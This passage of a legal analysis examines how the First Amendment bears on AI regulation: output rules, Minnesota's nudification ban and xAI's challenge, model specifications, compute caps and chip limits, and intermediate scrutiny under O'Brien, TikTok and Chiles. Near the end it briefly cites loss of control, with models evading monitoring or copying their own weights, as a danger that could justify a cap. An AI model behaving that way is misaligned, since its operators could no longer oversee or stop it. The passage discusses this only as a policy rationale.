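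The state also could not save the rule by limiting it to unprotected speech. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that the government may single out threats against the president, because they are especially dangerous, but may not punish only the threats that mention his policy on aid to inner cities. A law against chatbots that incite riots for one political cause would therefore fail, although a law that covered incitement for any cause would not.

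The government may choose which opinions to express in its own speech, and it has some freedom in choosing a model for its own use. Neither point helps justify a law that controls what private companies offer to the public.

### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification law

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools is much closer to Rule C than to Rule D, because it forbids a kind of output and penalises the company that supplies the tool. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. The law bars anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting users do this with it, but exempts tools that require substantial skill from the user.

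The state can seek up to $500,000 for each access, download or use, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times her actual damages. The law has no exception for people who consent to the image, and a company can violate it without knowing what the user did.

One legislator out of 198 voted against the Minnesota law that X.AI is challenging. Three women had told a House committee that a man they trusted had used the kind of software it covers on their photographs and those of dozens of others, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

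xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. To show that the law covers too much speech, it pointed to images that show no nudity, political satire such as a male politician as a shirtless strongman, and pictures that the subject wanted. It objected to liability without knowledge and cited existing laws on the distribution of intimate fakes as less restrictive alternatives.

Minnesota first argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake and cannot speak for its users, because its terms already forbid them to nudify real people. A developer that already refuses weapon questions would face the same argument if it challenged Rule C. It could reply that the rule would make it block lawful answers as a precaution. xAI has similarly said that Minnesota's law would force it to restrict its image-editing features. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong,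 2026) reported that Grok had changed in the state before the judge ruled on xAI's request for an injunction.

The state also argues, citing *Corley* and *Defense Distributed*, that the law is content-neutral because it regulates what a tool can do. This is the weakest part of its case, because Minnesota's law identifies the forbidden function by what the resulting picture shows, whereas DeCSS, the program in *Corley*, unlocked a disc whatever film was on it. The state quotes *Ward* as saying that the government's purpose is the controlling consideration, but *Reed* later held that a good purpose does not make a law content-neutral if it is content-based on its face.

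If strict scrutiny applies, the state cites *Williams-Yulee* to show that some laws survive it. The state argues that the injury to a person's dignity occurs when the tool makes the image, so laws on distribution come too late. It adds that more than half of victims do not know who was responsible. xAI says that in 2026 it has suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children. Those figures give the state strong evidence that existing laws have not solved the problem, far better than anything California offered in *Brown*.

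They do not explain why the law also covers consenting adults. Minnesota argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That argument would help under intermediate scrutiny, but under strict scrutiny a court asks whether the state could have exempted this speech without making the law less effective. The state's better argument is that an app cannot easily verify who has consented.

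Texas's law is narrower. According to the Free Speech Center, a site or app owner there is liable for a nudified image only if the owner failed to take it down promptly or knew that the person had not consented. Minnesota could reply that this does not prevent the initial injury.

Minnesota's Supreme Court had also upheld a narrower law, against distributing intimate images without consent, in *State v. Casillas* (2020). Techdirt calls that decision a roadmap that the legislature ignored. The attorney general cites it to argue that such images are unprotected, but the court treated them as protected speech and upheld the law because it passed strict scrutiny. The difference matters, since the law passed that test partly because it applied only to images distributed without consent.

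The Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to the Minnesota ban, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota backed an earlier version of the bill but opposed the final one, Techdirt reports.

On July 31 and again on September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. MPR News reported that he called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later. He cited xAI's delay in suing and the public interest, which he said tipped "steeply" towards the state (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). AI Challenge Watch notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits.

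Minnesota could enforce the law for only two months. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted xAI an injunction that put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). An appeals court usually considers the challenger's chances of success before granting such an order, so the judges presumably saw some merit in xAI's case, but they have not held that the law is unconstitutional.

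Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, writes that the appeal may clarify what state of mind a legislature must require before it penalises an AI company. A ruling on that question would bear directly on the protocol draft of Rule C. But the Eighth Circuit could decide the appeal on narrower grounds. Frank based his decision on delay and harm, and in another free-speech case in 2026 the same appeals court ruled on irreparable harm alone, without discussing the merits.

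### Rules on a developer's model specification

A legislature might try to influence outputs before a model produces them, by regulating the document in which a developer sets out how the model should behave. Developers call this document a model specification or a constitution, and some use it in training. It may tell the model to be honest, to stay neutral on disputed political questions or to refuse help with weapons. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Nicolas McMullan and Frazier (2026) write that a small change to these documents can do more to align a model's behaviour with human values than a small change elsewhere. They argue that regulating the documents' contents raises First Amendment problems.

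For the document itself, that seems right. People write a specification in ordinary language, other people read it, and it contains views about what is good, so it is much easier to classify as speech than model weights are. A law that ordered a developer to delete a paragraph on political neutrality, or to insert one praising the nation's history, would dictate a private speaker's message. Courts would apply strict scrutiny, and a requirement to state an opinion would fail for the same reasons as Rule D.

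The best reply is that a specification is also a manufacturing instruction. A car maker's engineering manual is speech too, but the government can require working brakes and let the company write whatever manual produces them. By the same reasoning, a state could require that a model controlling a bank account never transfer money without the owner's approval, without regulating the specification itself. The developer might have to change the specification to comply, but that would be an incidental effect of a rule about conduct. Salib's comparison of some training to inspecting brake shoes supports this.

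The reply works well for rules about what a model does, but poorly for rules about what it tells people. If the law requires a model to give balanced answers about abortion, it regulates text on a political subject, even if the specification is called a manual. A requirement that a model refuse to give instructions for biological weapons would face the same analysis as Rule C. The government gains nothing by applying such a rule to the specification instead of the output, and prescribing the specification's wording would weaken its case, because a developer could often achieve the same result with different words.

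Government purchasing is a harder case for McMullan and Frazier's argument. They point to a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government and to later procurement rules based on what officials call unbiased AI principles. An agency can decide what kind of model its own staff should use, much as a public school can choose its textbooks. But in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups it funded to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition controlled their speech outside the funded programme. A contract is therefore fairly safe under the First Amendment if it only sets the behaviour of the copy an agency buys, but probably not if it requires the developer to adopt the same political principles in the model it sells to everyone else.

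## Limits on chips and training compute

Rule A, the compute cap, limits training runs to 10^26 operations and restricts chip holdings, regardless of what a model writes. A government defending the rule would first argue that it does not restrict anyone's speech. If the court agreed, it would apply only rational-basis review, a lenient standard.

### Chips as ordinary goods

Governments often limit how much of a dangerous material, such as explosives, a company may hold, and these limits are not generally considered speech laws. Advanced chips are also goods, and a training run is an industrial process that uses electricity and cooling water and produces nothing to read while it is under way. Mark and Scher's passing remark about hardware is weak support for this argument, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents their project as a starting point on a subject outside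 the supervising team's expertise. Two Supreme Court decisions about businesses that dealt in speech would give the government stronger support.

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the government brought an antitrust suit against a news agency owned by more than 1,200 newspapers. The agency's by-laws forbade members to sell news to outsiders and helped them keep local competitors from joining. The agency argued that the suit violated the freedom of the press. The Court disagreed, because a publisher has to obey the same commercial rules as other businesses. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot escape a general limit on chips just because its product is text. But the Court also thought that enforcing antitrust law would help more people publish news, and a compute cap has no such benefit.

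*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) is a closer precedent because the law at issue shut a bookshop completely. An undercover deputy sheriff saw customers having sex in an adult bookshop near Buffalo, New York, and reported that prostitutes were soliciting there. A state health law let officials close for a year any building used for prostitution. New York's highest court held that the state should have tried something narrower, since closing the shop also stopped book sales. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 because the sexual activity expressed nothing, the law applied to every kind of building, and the owners could sell the same books elsewhere.

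The Court said that a general law of this kind needs First Amendment review only if it is used to punish conduct with a significant expressive element, or if it regulates something non-expressive but has the "inevitable effect of singling out" people engaged in expression. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added in a concurrence that officials could not use a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop whose books they disliked.

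A developer would point out that the crimes in *Arcara* had nothing to do with the books, whereas training produces the product that people read. That distinction is fair, but it does not make training expressive. Running a printing press is not expressive either, and a press that breaks a noise ordinance gets no special treatment. The developer would have a better chance arguing that the cap singles out people engaged in expression, which depends on who would exceed the threshold.

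When the case returned to New York, the state's highest court ruled for the bookshop's owners under the state constitution, which it read as more protective than the First Amendment. A state that adopts a compute cap therefore has to consider its own constitution too.

### Ink, paper and money

The opposing argument is that people need tools to speak, so a government can silence them by withholding the tools. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending because nearly every way of reaching a mass audience costs money. It compared a spending ceiling to telling a driver that she may travel as far as she likes on a single tank of petrol. A developer could argue that Rule A's cap of 10^26 operations restricts speech in the same way.

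The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Congress had limited money spent on speech about candidates, while Rule A limits training for any purpose. Petrol rationing would also restrict campaign travel, but that would not make it a campaign-finance law.

The best precedent for the developer is *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota had taxed most retail sales since 1967 but exempted newspapers and other periodicals. In 1971 the legislature kept that exemption but put a 4% tax on the ink and paper that publications used. From 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper each publication used per year, which saved each one up to $4,000.

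In 1974 only 11 publishers, with 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation papers, still owed anything, and three of those publishers owed less than $1,000. The company that published Minneapolis's morning and evening papers paid $608,634 of the $893,355 collected, and it sued for a refund.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the tax for two separate reasons. The first was that Minnesota had singled out the press. Political pressure discourages a legislature from setting a ruinous rate on a tax that everyone pays. A special tax on newspapers lacks that check, and even the threat of raising it could discourage criticism of the government. Minnesota replied that its tax was lighter than the ordinary sales tax would have been. The Court rejected this argument, partly because judges are bad at comparing tax burdens and partly because a state allowed to treat the press differently could later treat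 it worse.

The second reason was the exemption, which Minnesota defended as fair to small papers, though the state gave no similar relief to small businesses outside the press. The Court thought the result looked like "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers". It found no sign that legislators had wanted to punish anyone, but held that the publisher did not need to prove such a motive. Justice Byron White would have decided the case on the exemption alone.

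In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), by contrast, the motive was clear. Louisiana imposed a 2% tax on advertising receipts, but only on newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week, which meant 13 of at least 124 publishers. All but one of the large papers had opposed Senator Huey Long, and he and the governor called the measure "a tax on lying" in a circular to legislators. The Court struck down the tax as a device to limit the circulation of information. Its opinion did not recount the quarrel with Long, and later judges have disagreed about how much the motive mattered.

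In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allows a state to tax some speakers and exempt others unless the tax risks suppressing particular ideas. Arkansas had extended its general sales tax to cable television while still exempting newspapers and magazines, and cable operators objected that they were speakers too. The Court upheld the tax because it applied to sales of goods and services across the economy, reached about 100 cable systems offering varied programming, and did not depend on what they showed.

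| Measure | Who paid | Who did not pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana advertising tax (*Grosjean*) | 13 large newspaper publishers | Smaller papers | Struck down |
| Minnesota ink and paper tax (*Minneapolis Star*) | 11 publishers in 1974 | Smaller papers, and all other industries | Struck down |
| Arkansas sales tax (*Leathers*) | Cable operators and sellers of most goods | Newspapers and magazines | Upheld |

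A law is therefore unconstitutional if it singles out the press, or a few of its members, for a special burden and the government cannot justify the difference. A law that singles out some speakers is usually constitutional if they bear the same burden as many other businesses and the law does not threaten particular ideas. A compute cap has features of both kinds of law.

### What a threshold of 10^26 catches

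Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for large training runs in 2023 and 2024, can perform just under 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they do useful work at about 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 290 days, to reach 10^26 operations.

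The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second. At the same 40%, it does 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Chip | 10,000 chips reach 10^26 in | 100,000 chips reach 10^26 in |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 290 days | About 29 days |
| B200 | About 129 days | About 13 days |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic can almost halve these times. A threshold that once took a large cluster most of a year to reach now takes one of the biggest clusters two weeks.

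The cap would still allow a capable model. Meta reported training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Rule A would allow a run more than twice that size. A company could therefore still build a chatbot that discusses any subject in fluent prose, which makes it harder to argue that the cap shuts anyone out of a medium.

The exact number of models now above the threshold is unknown because most leading developers do not publish their training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both several times over it. That year, researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 45 to 148 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. A rough guess for December 2026 is a few dozen models from about ten companies.

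### How closely the cap resembles the ink tax

Ten companies is uncomfortably close to Minnesota's 11 publishers. Both laws regulate an input and exempt those who use less than a set amount. Nearly all the companies above the compute threshold make general-purpose models that write text. Weather simulation and oil exploration can also use enormous amounts of computation, but they mostly do not involve training a model, so the training half of Rule A would not reach them. A developer could argue that the cap has the "inevitable effect" the Court described in *Arcara*, that of singling out those engaged in expressive activity.

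It could add that the cap lacks a political check, because if it stops ten companies and costs other businesses nothing directly, few voters have a reason to object when the legislature lowers the threshold or offers a favoured company a waiver. A cap is also harsher than a 4% tax, because the Minneapolis publisher could pay the tax and print as much as it liked, while a developer cannot pay to exceed the cap.

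The government can give a good reason for a compute threshold if models become more dangerous as their training compute grows. In *Minneapolis Star*, the Court allowed that "some special characteristic of the press" could justify special treatment. Minnesota had no such justification, because a given amount of ink did no more harm when a large newspaper used it than when a small one did. A compute threshold, by contrast, would put the burden on the more dangerous models. It could apply to very few developers without suggesting that the legislature wants to punish them, just as a safety rule for dams above a certain height may apply to very few owners.

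*TikTok* also helps the government a great deal. The Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a law that named a single company, so a developer cannot get strict scrutiny just by showing that a cap affects only a few companies.

But the government's answer depends on evidence that may become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can soon do everything that worried the legislature about larger ones, the threshold will still burden the same few companies, but the reason for choosing them will be weaker. Lowering the threshold would restore the connection to danger and spread the burden among more companies. It would also stop more people from building models, including university laboratories with a stronger claim to be doing research.

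The other half of Rule A, the limit on holding advanced chips, is easier to defend. It would apply to cloud providers, banks, drug companies and government contractors, whether or not they train models. This breadth makes it resemble the sales tax in *Leathers*, and the legislature would have to answer to the many businesses that object to the limit.

A court would probably either follow *Arcara* and find no First Amendment issue, or assume some burden on speech and apply the intermediate scrutiny test that *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) set for incidental burdens. Strict scrutiny is unlikely unless the legislature drafts or explains the cap badly.

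### The claimed right to compute

Some opponents of such limits claim a broader right to compute. *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, applies this idea to a law that forbids people to train or use models above a certain size. It accepts that some computation is purely functional, such as the calculations that steer a driverless car. But generative models commonly produce prose, music and images, so a limit on computing with them would restrict expression, and an artist could argue that this effect is far more than incidental.

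An argument against training caps that depends only on the amount of expression lost applies too broadly. Electricity rationing or a strike at a chip factory's only supplier would also stop artists from using image generators. Courts consider why the government imposed a burden and on whom, as well as how much expression is lost. The argument is stronger against a ban on using existing large models, because that would take a working tool away from particular artists. Under a training cap, they could keep using every model already on the market.

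No court has recognised a free-standing First Amendment right to compute, but Montana has created a right to compute by statute. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows the state to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and almost anything else that processes information. The act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means.

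Montana's law essentially applies strict scrutiny to limits on chips, without requiring anyone to prove that chips are speech. The legislature based it on the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution. However, the operative section covers restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", and a judge could read that phrase as describing every restriction on computing or as something the challenger has to prove. On the second reading, a company might again have to argue about whether training is speech, although it could rely on its property rights instead.

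A compute cap would not automatically fail in Montana. The act gives a non-exhaustive list of compelling interests, including fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances caused by data centres. Its preamble also notes that industry leaders worry about high risks to public health and safety from some uses of powerful computing. The state would still have to show that a cap was necessary and that testing or security rules would not be enough.

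The act applies only to state and local government and expressly does not preempt federal law, so it could not stop Congress from adopting Rule A. A later Montana legislature could also repeal it or create an exception by passing an ordinary statute.

Other states have considered similar laws. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) counted two bills in New Hampshire and others in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, apparently based on a model bill from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council. The article, published in May 2026, named only Montana as having signed such a law. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes the bills, told the outlet that her right to compute ends where the government has legitimate reasons to regulate access to AI. Rational-basis review already requires roughly that, so she was in effect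 rejecting the stricter test that the bills would introduce.

In New Hampshire, the House rejected a constitutional amendment on the right to compute in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The House passed an ordinary bill in March, and the Senate sent it to further study in May, according to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). Ohio's bill went from committee to the full House, but the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page showed no vote there as of August 2026.

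The *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind cities and state agencies but expressly excludes the General Assembly. It would stop an agency from setting a compute cap under its general powers, but Ohio's legislators could still enact one.

### Tracking chips and pausing data centres

A legislature can also restrict computing power without counting training operations. Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis propose several methods in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Governments could track chips from the factory, gather them in registered data centres and monitor how the chips are used.

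These measures pose different degrees of free-speech risk. A chip register records who owns the hardware and where it is, much like an aircraft register. Monitoring can be almost as neutral about content if inspectors check only how many chips work together and for how long. It becomes more intrusive if they examine the training data or the model's answers, because officials could then treat two runs of equal size differently based on their content. Export controls on chips or models raise separate questions about foreign trade and national security.

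Data-centre moratoria are the bluntest of these measures and the only ones with a recent American example. On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stops construction of large data centres for up to a year. The order covers facilities of at least 50 megawatts (Coen, 2026, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) called it the first statewide moratorium in the country.

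New York's legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium, but Hughes (2026) wrote in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that Governor Hochul decided to act alone. ION Analytics (2026) put the threshold in the legislature's bill at 20 megawatts and listed proposals in Georgia, Maryland, Minnesota and several other states that had died without a floor vote.

A free-speech challenge to New York's order would be hard to win. Large data centres store bank records and hospital files as well as running chatbots, and the size limit applies to all of them. Hochul said that progress should not bring higher utility bills, depleted water supplies or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Those are ordinary reasons for regulating a building, and the order resembles the closure in *Arcara* more than the tax in *Minneapolis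 Star*. In its campaign page *Tell Governor Hochul to Sign These Bills*, the ACLU, which often sues over free speech, urged her to sign both the legislature's moratorium and a bill against book bans. The group evidently saw no conflict between the two bills, though the page is not a legal opinion.

However, a moratorium is a poor substitute for Rule A. If each B200 needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and its share of other equipment, a data centre just under 50 megawatts could run almost 25,000 of them and reach 10^26 operations in a little over 50 days. Developers can also keep training models in existing data centres or build new ones in another state.

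A legislature also could not simply use New York's reasons to justify a compute cap. A cap on each training run does little to protect a town's water supply, because a company could use the same chips for several smaller runs or to answer users' questions. If the stated reason fits the rule so badly, a judge may wonder whether the legislature had another reason.

### Drafting a cap that stays away from speech

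The legally safest cap would limit a physical quantity, the number of computing operations used to train any machine-learning model, regardless of who owns the model or what it produces. It would also specify whether later rounds of training count towards the total. Inspectors should be able to enforce it using chip inventories, electricity use and computer logs. Exemptions for favoured subjects would remove much of the cap's legal protection by making it depend on content.

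The findings should explain why the danger begins near the chosen number, with evidence about, for instance, cyberattacks or models that escape their operators' control. Minnesota lost partly because it could justify its $100,000 threshold only with a vague idea of fairness. A legislature that copies 10^26 operations from another statute without explaining the figure would have a similar problem. The statute should also require regular review of the number, since training compute and the abilities of smaller models change quickly.

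The statute should leave people free to write and publish training code, discuss methods and use any model below the limit. This would help the government show that it was restricting the amount of computation and that developers still had other ways to communicate. A special tax on companies that make language models would be riskier than a general cap because it would closely resemble the tax on ink and paper.

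Waivers need particular care because an official who can excuse a company from the cap whenever she thinks it is in the public interest could favor developers whose chatbots flatter the government. A safer statute would set measurable conditions, such as specified protections against theft of the model weights, and grant the same waiver to every company that meets them.

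## How an incidental burden on speech is justified

A court might find that Rule A, the compute cap, burdens speech, perhaps because it stops a developer from building a planned language model. If the cap is content-neutral, the government can still defend it under intermediate scrutiny. For incidental burdens, that test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968).

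### The burned draft card

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card, the certificate showing that he had registered for military service, on the steps of a South Boston courthouse. He did it in front of a sizable crowd to turn people against the Vietnam War. A federal statute made it a crime to knowingly destroy a draft card, and a jury convicted him.

The Supreme Court assumed that O'Brien's act was partly expressive but upheld his conviction by seven votes to one. It held that the government may burden such expression if a law meets four conditions:

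1. The law is within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to the interest.

The statute met the first two conditions because Congress may raise armies, and draft cards helped it do so, for example by letting officials check quickly whether a man had registered. It met the third because a missing card caused the same trouble whether its owner had burned it at a protest or shredded it at home. It met the fourth because the Court saw no narrower rule that would have kept the cards intact.

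Congress banned the destruction of draft cards only in 1965. According to the encyclopedia entry *O'Brien, United States v. 391 U.S. 367 (1968)*, the legislative history made clear that the ban was aimed at antiwar protest. The Court upheld it anyway. The decision therefore helps a government defend a law that has a solid neutral purpose, even if some legislators also wanted to suppress protest.

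The third condition can decide a case by itself. In 1989 the Court refused to apply the *O'Brien* test to the conviction of a man who had burned an American flag in Texas. The state wanted to protect the flag as a national symbol, and burning a flag threatens that symbol only through the message it sends.

### How later cases changed the test

A law can meet the fourth condition, despite the word "essential", even if a gentler law is possible. In *Ward*, the dispute over New York City's sound equipment, an appeals court had struck down the city's rule because there were less intrusive ways to control the volume. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a rule is narrow enough if the government would achieve its aim less effectively without it and the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A rule still fails if a substantial part of the burden does nothing to advance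 the aim.

Two Supreme Court decisions about cable television address how much evidence the government needs to justify such a burden. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, fearing that the stations would otherwise lose their audience and close. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Court sent the case back because the government had not yet shown that the danger was real. After 18 more months of fact-finding, the Court upheld the law in 1997 by five votes to four. It gave substantial deference to Congress's predictions, asking only whether they were reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. It also considered how much speech the law had displaced, noting that about 95% of cable systems had not dropped any programming to comply.

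*McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) made the test harder for the government to meet. Massachusetts had barred most people from standing within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic, which stopped Eleanor McCullen from talking quietly with women on their way in. The state wanted to prevent obstruction, but its evidence mostly concerned one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings. The state had not prosecuted anyone for obstruction under its older laws for at least 17 years. The Court struck down the law unanimously. It held that the government must show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, not just that the chosen rule is easier to enforce.

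Under *Ward*, a legislature doesn't have to choose the rule that burdens speech least, but under *McCullen* it must be able to explain why it didn't choose one that burdens speech much less.

### The TikTok law

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that First Amendment review applied to a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to give up control of the platform. The Court said it had no clear framework for laws that regulate something non-expressive but fall disproportionately on speakers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that review applied. Because the majority left the question open, neither side in a dispute over Rule A could cite the decision as settling whether a compute cap burdens speech.

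The Supreme Court found the law content-neutral partly because TikTok could not avoid it by changing what appeared on the app. The same reasoning supports treating Rule A as content-neutral, because a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations could not avoid the rule by changing its model's outputs.

TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because it had better ways to get such information. The Court upheld the law without evidence that China had ever used TikTok to obtain the data. It relied on Chinese law, which lets the government require companies to hand over data, and on China's long history of collecting data about Americans. It did not rely on the classified evidence that the U.S. government had filed.

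The company and its users proposed alternatives, including disclosure requirements, limits on data sharing and a security agreement that TikTok had negotiated with officials. The Court answered that the government has latitude in choosing among content-neutral solutions. It distinguished *McCullen* because the government in TikTok's case had not ignored less restrictive methods "already proven effective".

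Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, examined some alternatives himself. He reasoned that warning TikTok's users would not protect the people in their contact lists. He also thought that criminal penalties would not deter Chinese agents, and that the software might be too large and complex for investigators to detect violations. He gave weight to the years officials had spent negotiating with the company before Congress acted.

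The Court avoided choosing a test for the law's mixed motives by relying on evidence that Congress would have acted on data collection alone. The House report was overwhelmingly about data, and no legislator seemed to dispute the danger of collecting it. The bill passed 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. The users pointed out that the law also barred a divested TikTok from cooperating with ByteDance on its recommendation algorithm, which sounds like a concern about content. The Court accepted the government's reply that ByteDance trains the algorithm on Americans' data.

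The Court called its holding inherently narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would require a separate inquiry. It also decided the case only a week after oral argument. The Court's reasoning on deference and alternatives strongly supports a compute cap, but the case involved a foreign adversary, and most developers subject to Rule A would be American companies.

### Texas's age checks

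In the Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six Justices extended *O'Brien* to a law that refers to speech directly. They reasoned in four steps:

1. Texas may keep children from seeing material that is obscene for children.
2. That power includes the ordinary means of using it, such as asking for proof of age.
3. Nobody, adult or child, therefore has a right to see the material without proving their age.
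4. Any burden on adults is incidental to a rule about unprotected activity.

Applying intermediate scrutiny made the law easy to defend. The majority said that the filtering software that had persuaded the trial court would not matter even if it worked at least as well as age checks. But the majority also called the test "deferential but not toothless". Texas could not, for example, demand an affidavit from each visitor's biological parent.

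Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the majority had called the burden "incidental" to apply a less demanding test. She listed laws the Court had upheld under *O'Brien*: bans on destroying draft cards, sleeping in parks, re-entering military bases and public nudity. Each regulated conduct that only occasionally conveyed a message. The Texas law applied only to websites with a certain amount of sexual content, so she said the burden on speech was "the very thing the statute does". She also called the third step circular, because it defines an adult's right as already including the burden. She thought Texas should have had to show that no less restrictive method would work as well, and that it might have succeeded.

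Her criticism is persuasive as an account of *O'Brien*, but Rule A does not depend on the majority's reasoning. A limit on arithmetic operations is much more like the laws on her list than the Texas statute is. The one difference is that she described the effect on speech in those cases as rare, while a compute cap would affect speech every time it stopped a language model.

A government defending Rule C would be more tempted to rely on the decision. It could argue that weapon instructions are unprotected and that any loss to biology students is incidental. That argument works only if the instructions are unprotected, because the majority agreed with Kagan that a content-based burden on fully protected speech faces the same scrutiny as a ban.

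### When a government calls speech conduct

The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) limits a legislature's ability to avoid First Amendment scrutiny through careful wording. Colorado forbids licensed counsellors to try to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of clients under 18. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. Two lower courts upheld it under rational-basis review, reasoning that it regulated professional treatment and affected speech only incidentally.

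On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed 8–1. Gorsuch wrote that talking to a client does not become conduct because a state calls it a "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality". He added that it was not enough that the law mostly regulated conduct, such as physical interventions. He compared Chiles to a man convicted in California of disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with an obscenity about the draft. Laws against disturbing the peace usually apply to conduct such as brawling, but this man had only displayed words.

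According to the Supreme Court, a burden on speech is incidental in only two situations. The law may restrict speech because it is closely tied to separate unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. Or it may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops a protester from burning a flag. Colorado's law fit neither situation. The Court added that the law was viewpoint-based, because Chiles could support a client's identity but not help the client try to change it. The Court sent the case back for more demanding review rather than striking the law down.

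Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the majority had ignored the medical setting. *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* (Stohr, 2026) quotes her remark that Chiles "is not speaking in the ether". Kagan agreed with the majority but wrote separately that a content-based law that favored no viewpoint would raise a harder question, and Rule C is a law of that kind.

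A legislature could not save Rule C by rewriting it as a ban on "hazardous technical assistance services". If the service consists of words and the law applies because of what they explain, a court would treat the law as a rule on speech. *Chiles* left the rule about outdoor fires in place, and there is a good argument that Rule A benefits from it, so NetChoice goes too far in presenting the case as the end of the "labeling game" in cases about online speech.

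Under *Chiles*, when a developer brings an as-applied challenge, the government must show that its reason for stopping that particular language model is unrelated to what the model would write. Showing that the cap mostly affects other kinds of computing is not enough.

### The power and the purpose behind Rule A

Congress can easily meet the first *O'Brien* condition because it can regulate chips and models as goods and services sold across state lines. The condition is harder for a president or agency acting alone to meet. Courts blocked a 2020 executive order against TikTok because it went beyond the statute the president had relied on. Mark and Scher expect that agencies would need new legislation to restrict AI models. Without it, a court could strike down a cap before considering whether it violated the First Amendment.

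Preventing mass deaths or attacks on hospitals and power grids is an important interest. Whether that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression is a harder question, and depends on which danger the legislature has in mind.

| Danger | Does the harm depend on someone reading the output? | Evidence a court would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control: a model acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot stop it | No | Tests showing that models above the threshold evade monitoring or copy their own weights more often than smaller ones |
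| Cyberattack | Not when the model carries out the attack itself | Success rates in breaking into copies of real networks, compared by training compute, and records of real attacks |
| Biological weapons | Usually | Trials comparing people helped by models above and below the threshold |

Weapons are the riskiest basis for the cap, although they are probably the danger that voters understand best. The feared harm usually depends on someone reading the output, as with the pathogen test for Rule B, so a court could say that the cap's purpose is to keep information from readers.

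Loss of control and cyberattacks fit the third condition much better. A model that copies itself to another computer does harm even if nobody reads its output. The legislature could still mention weapons, but after *TikTok* its committee reports should make clear that it would have set the same cap for the other two reasons alone.

### The evidence for the threshold

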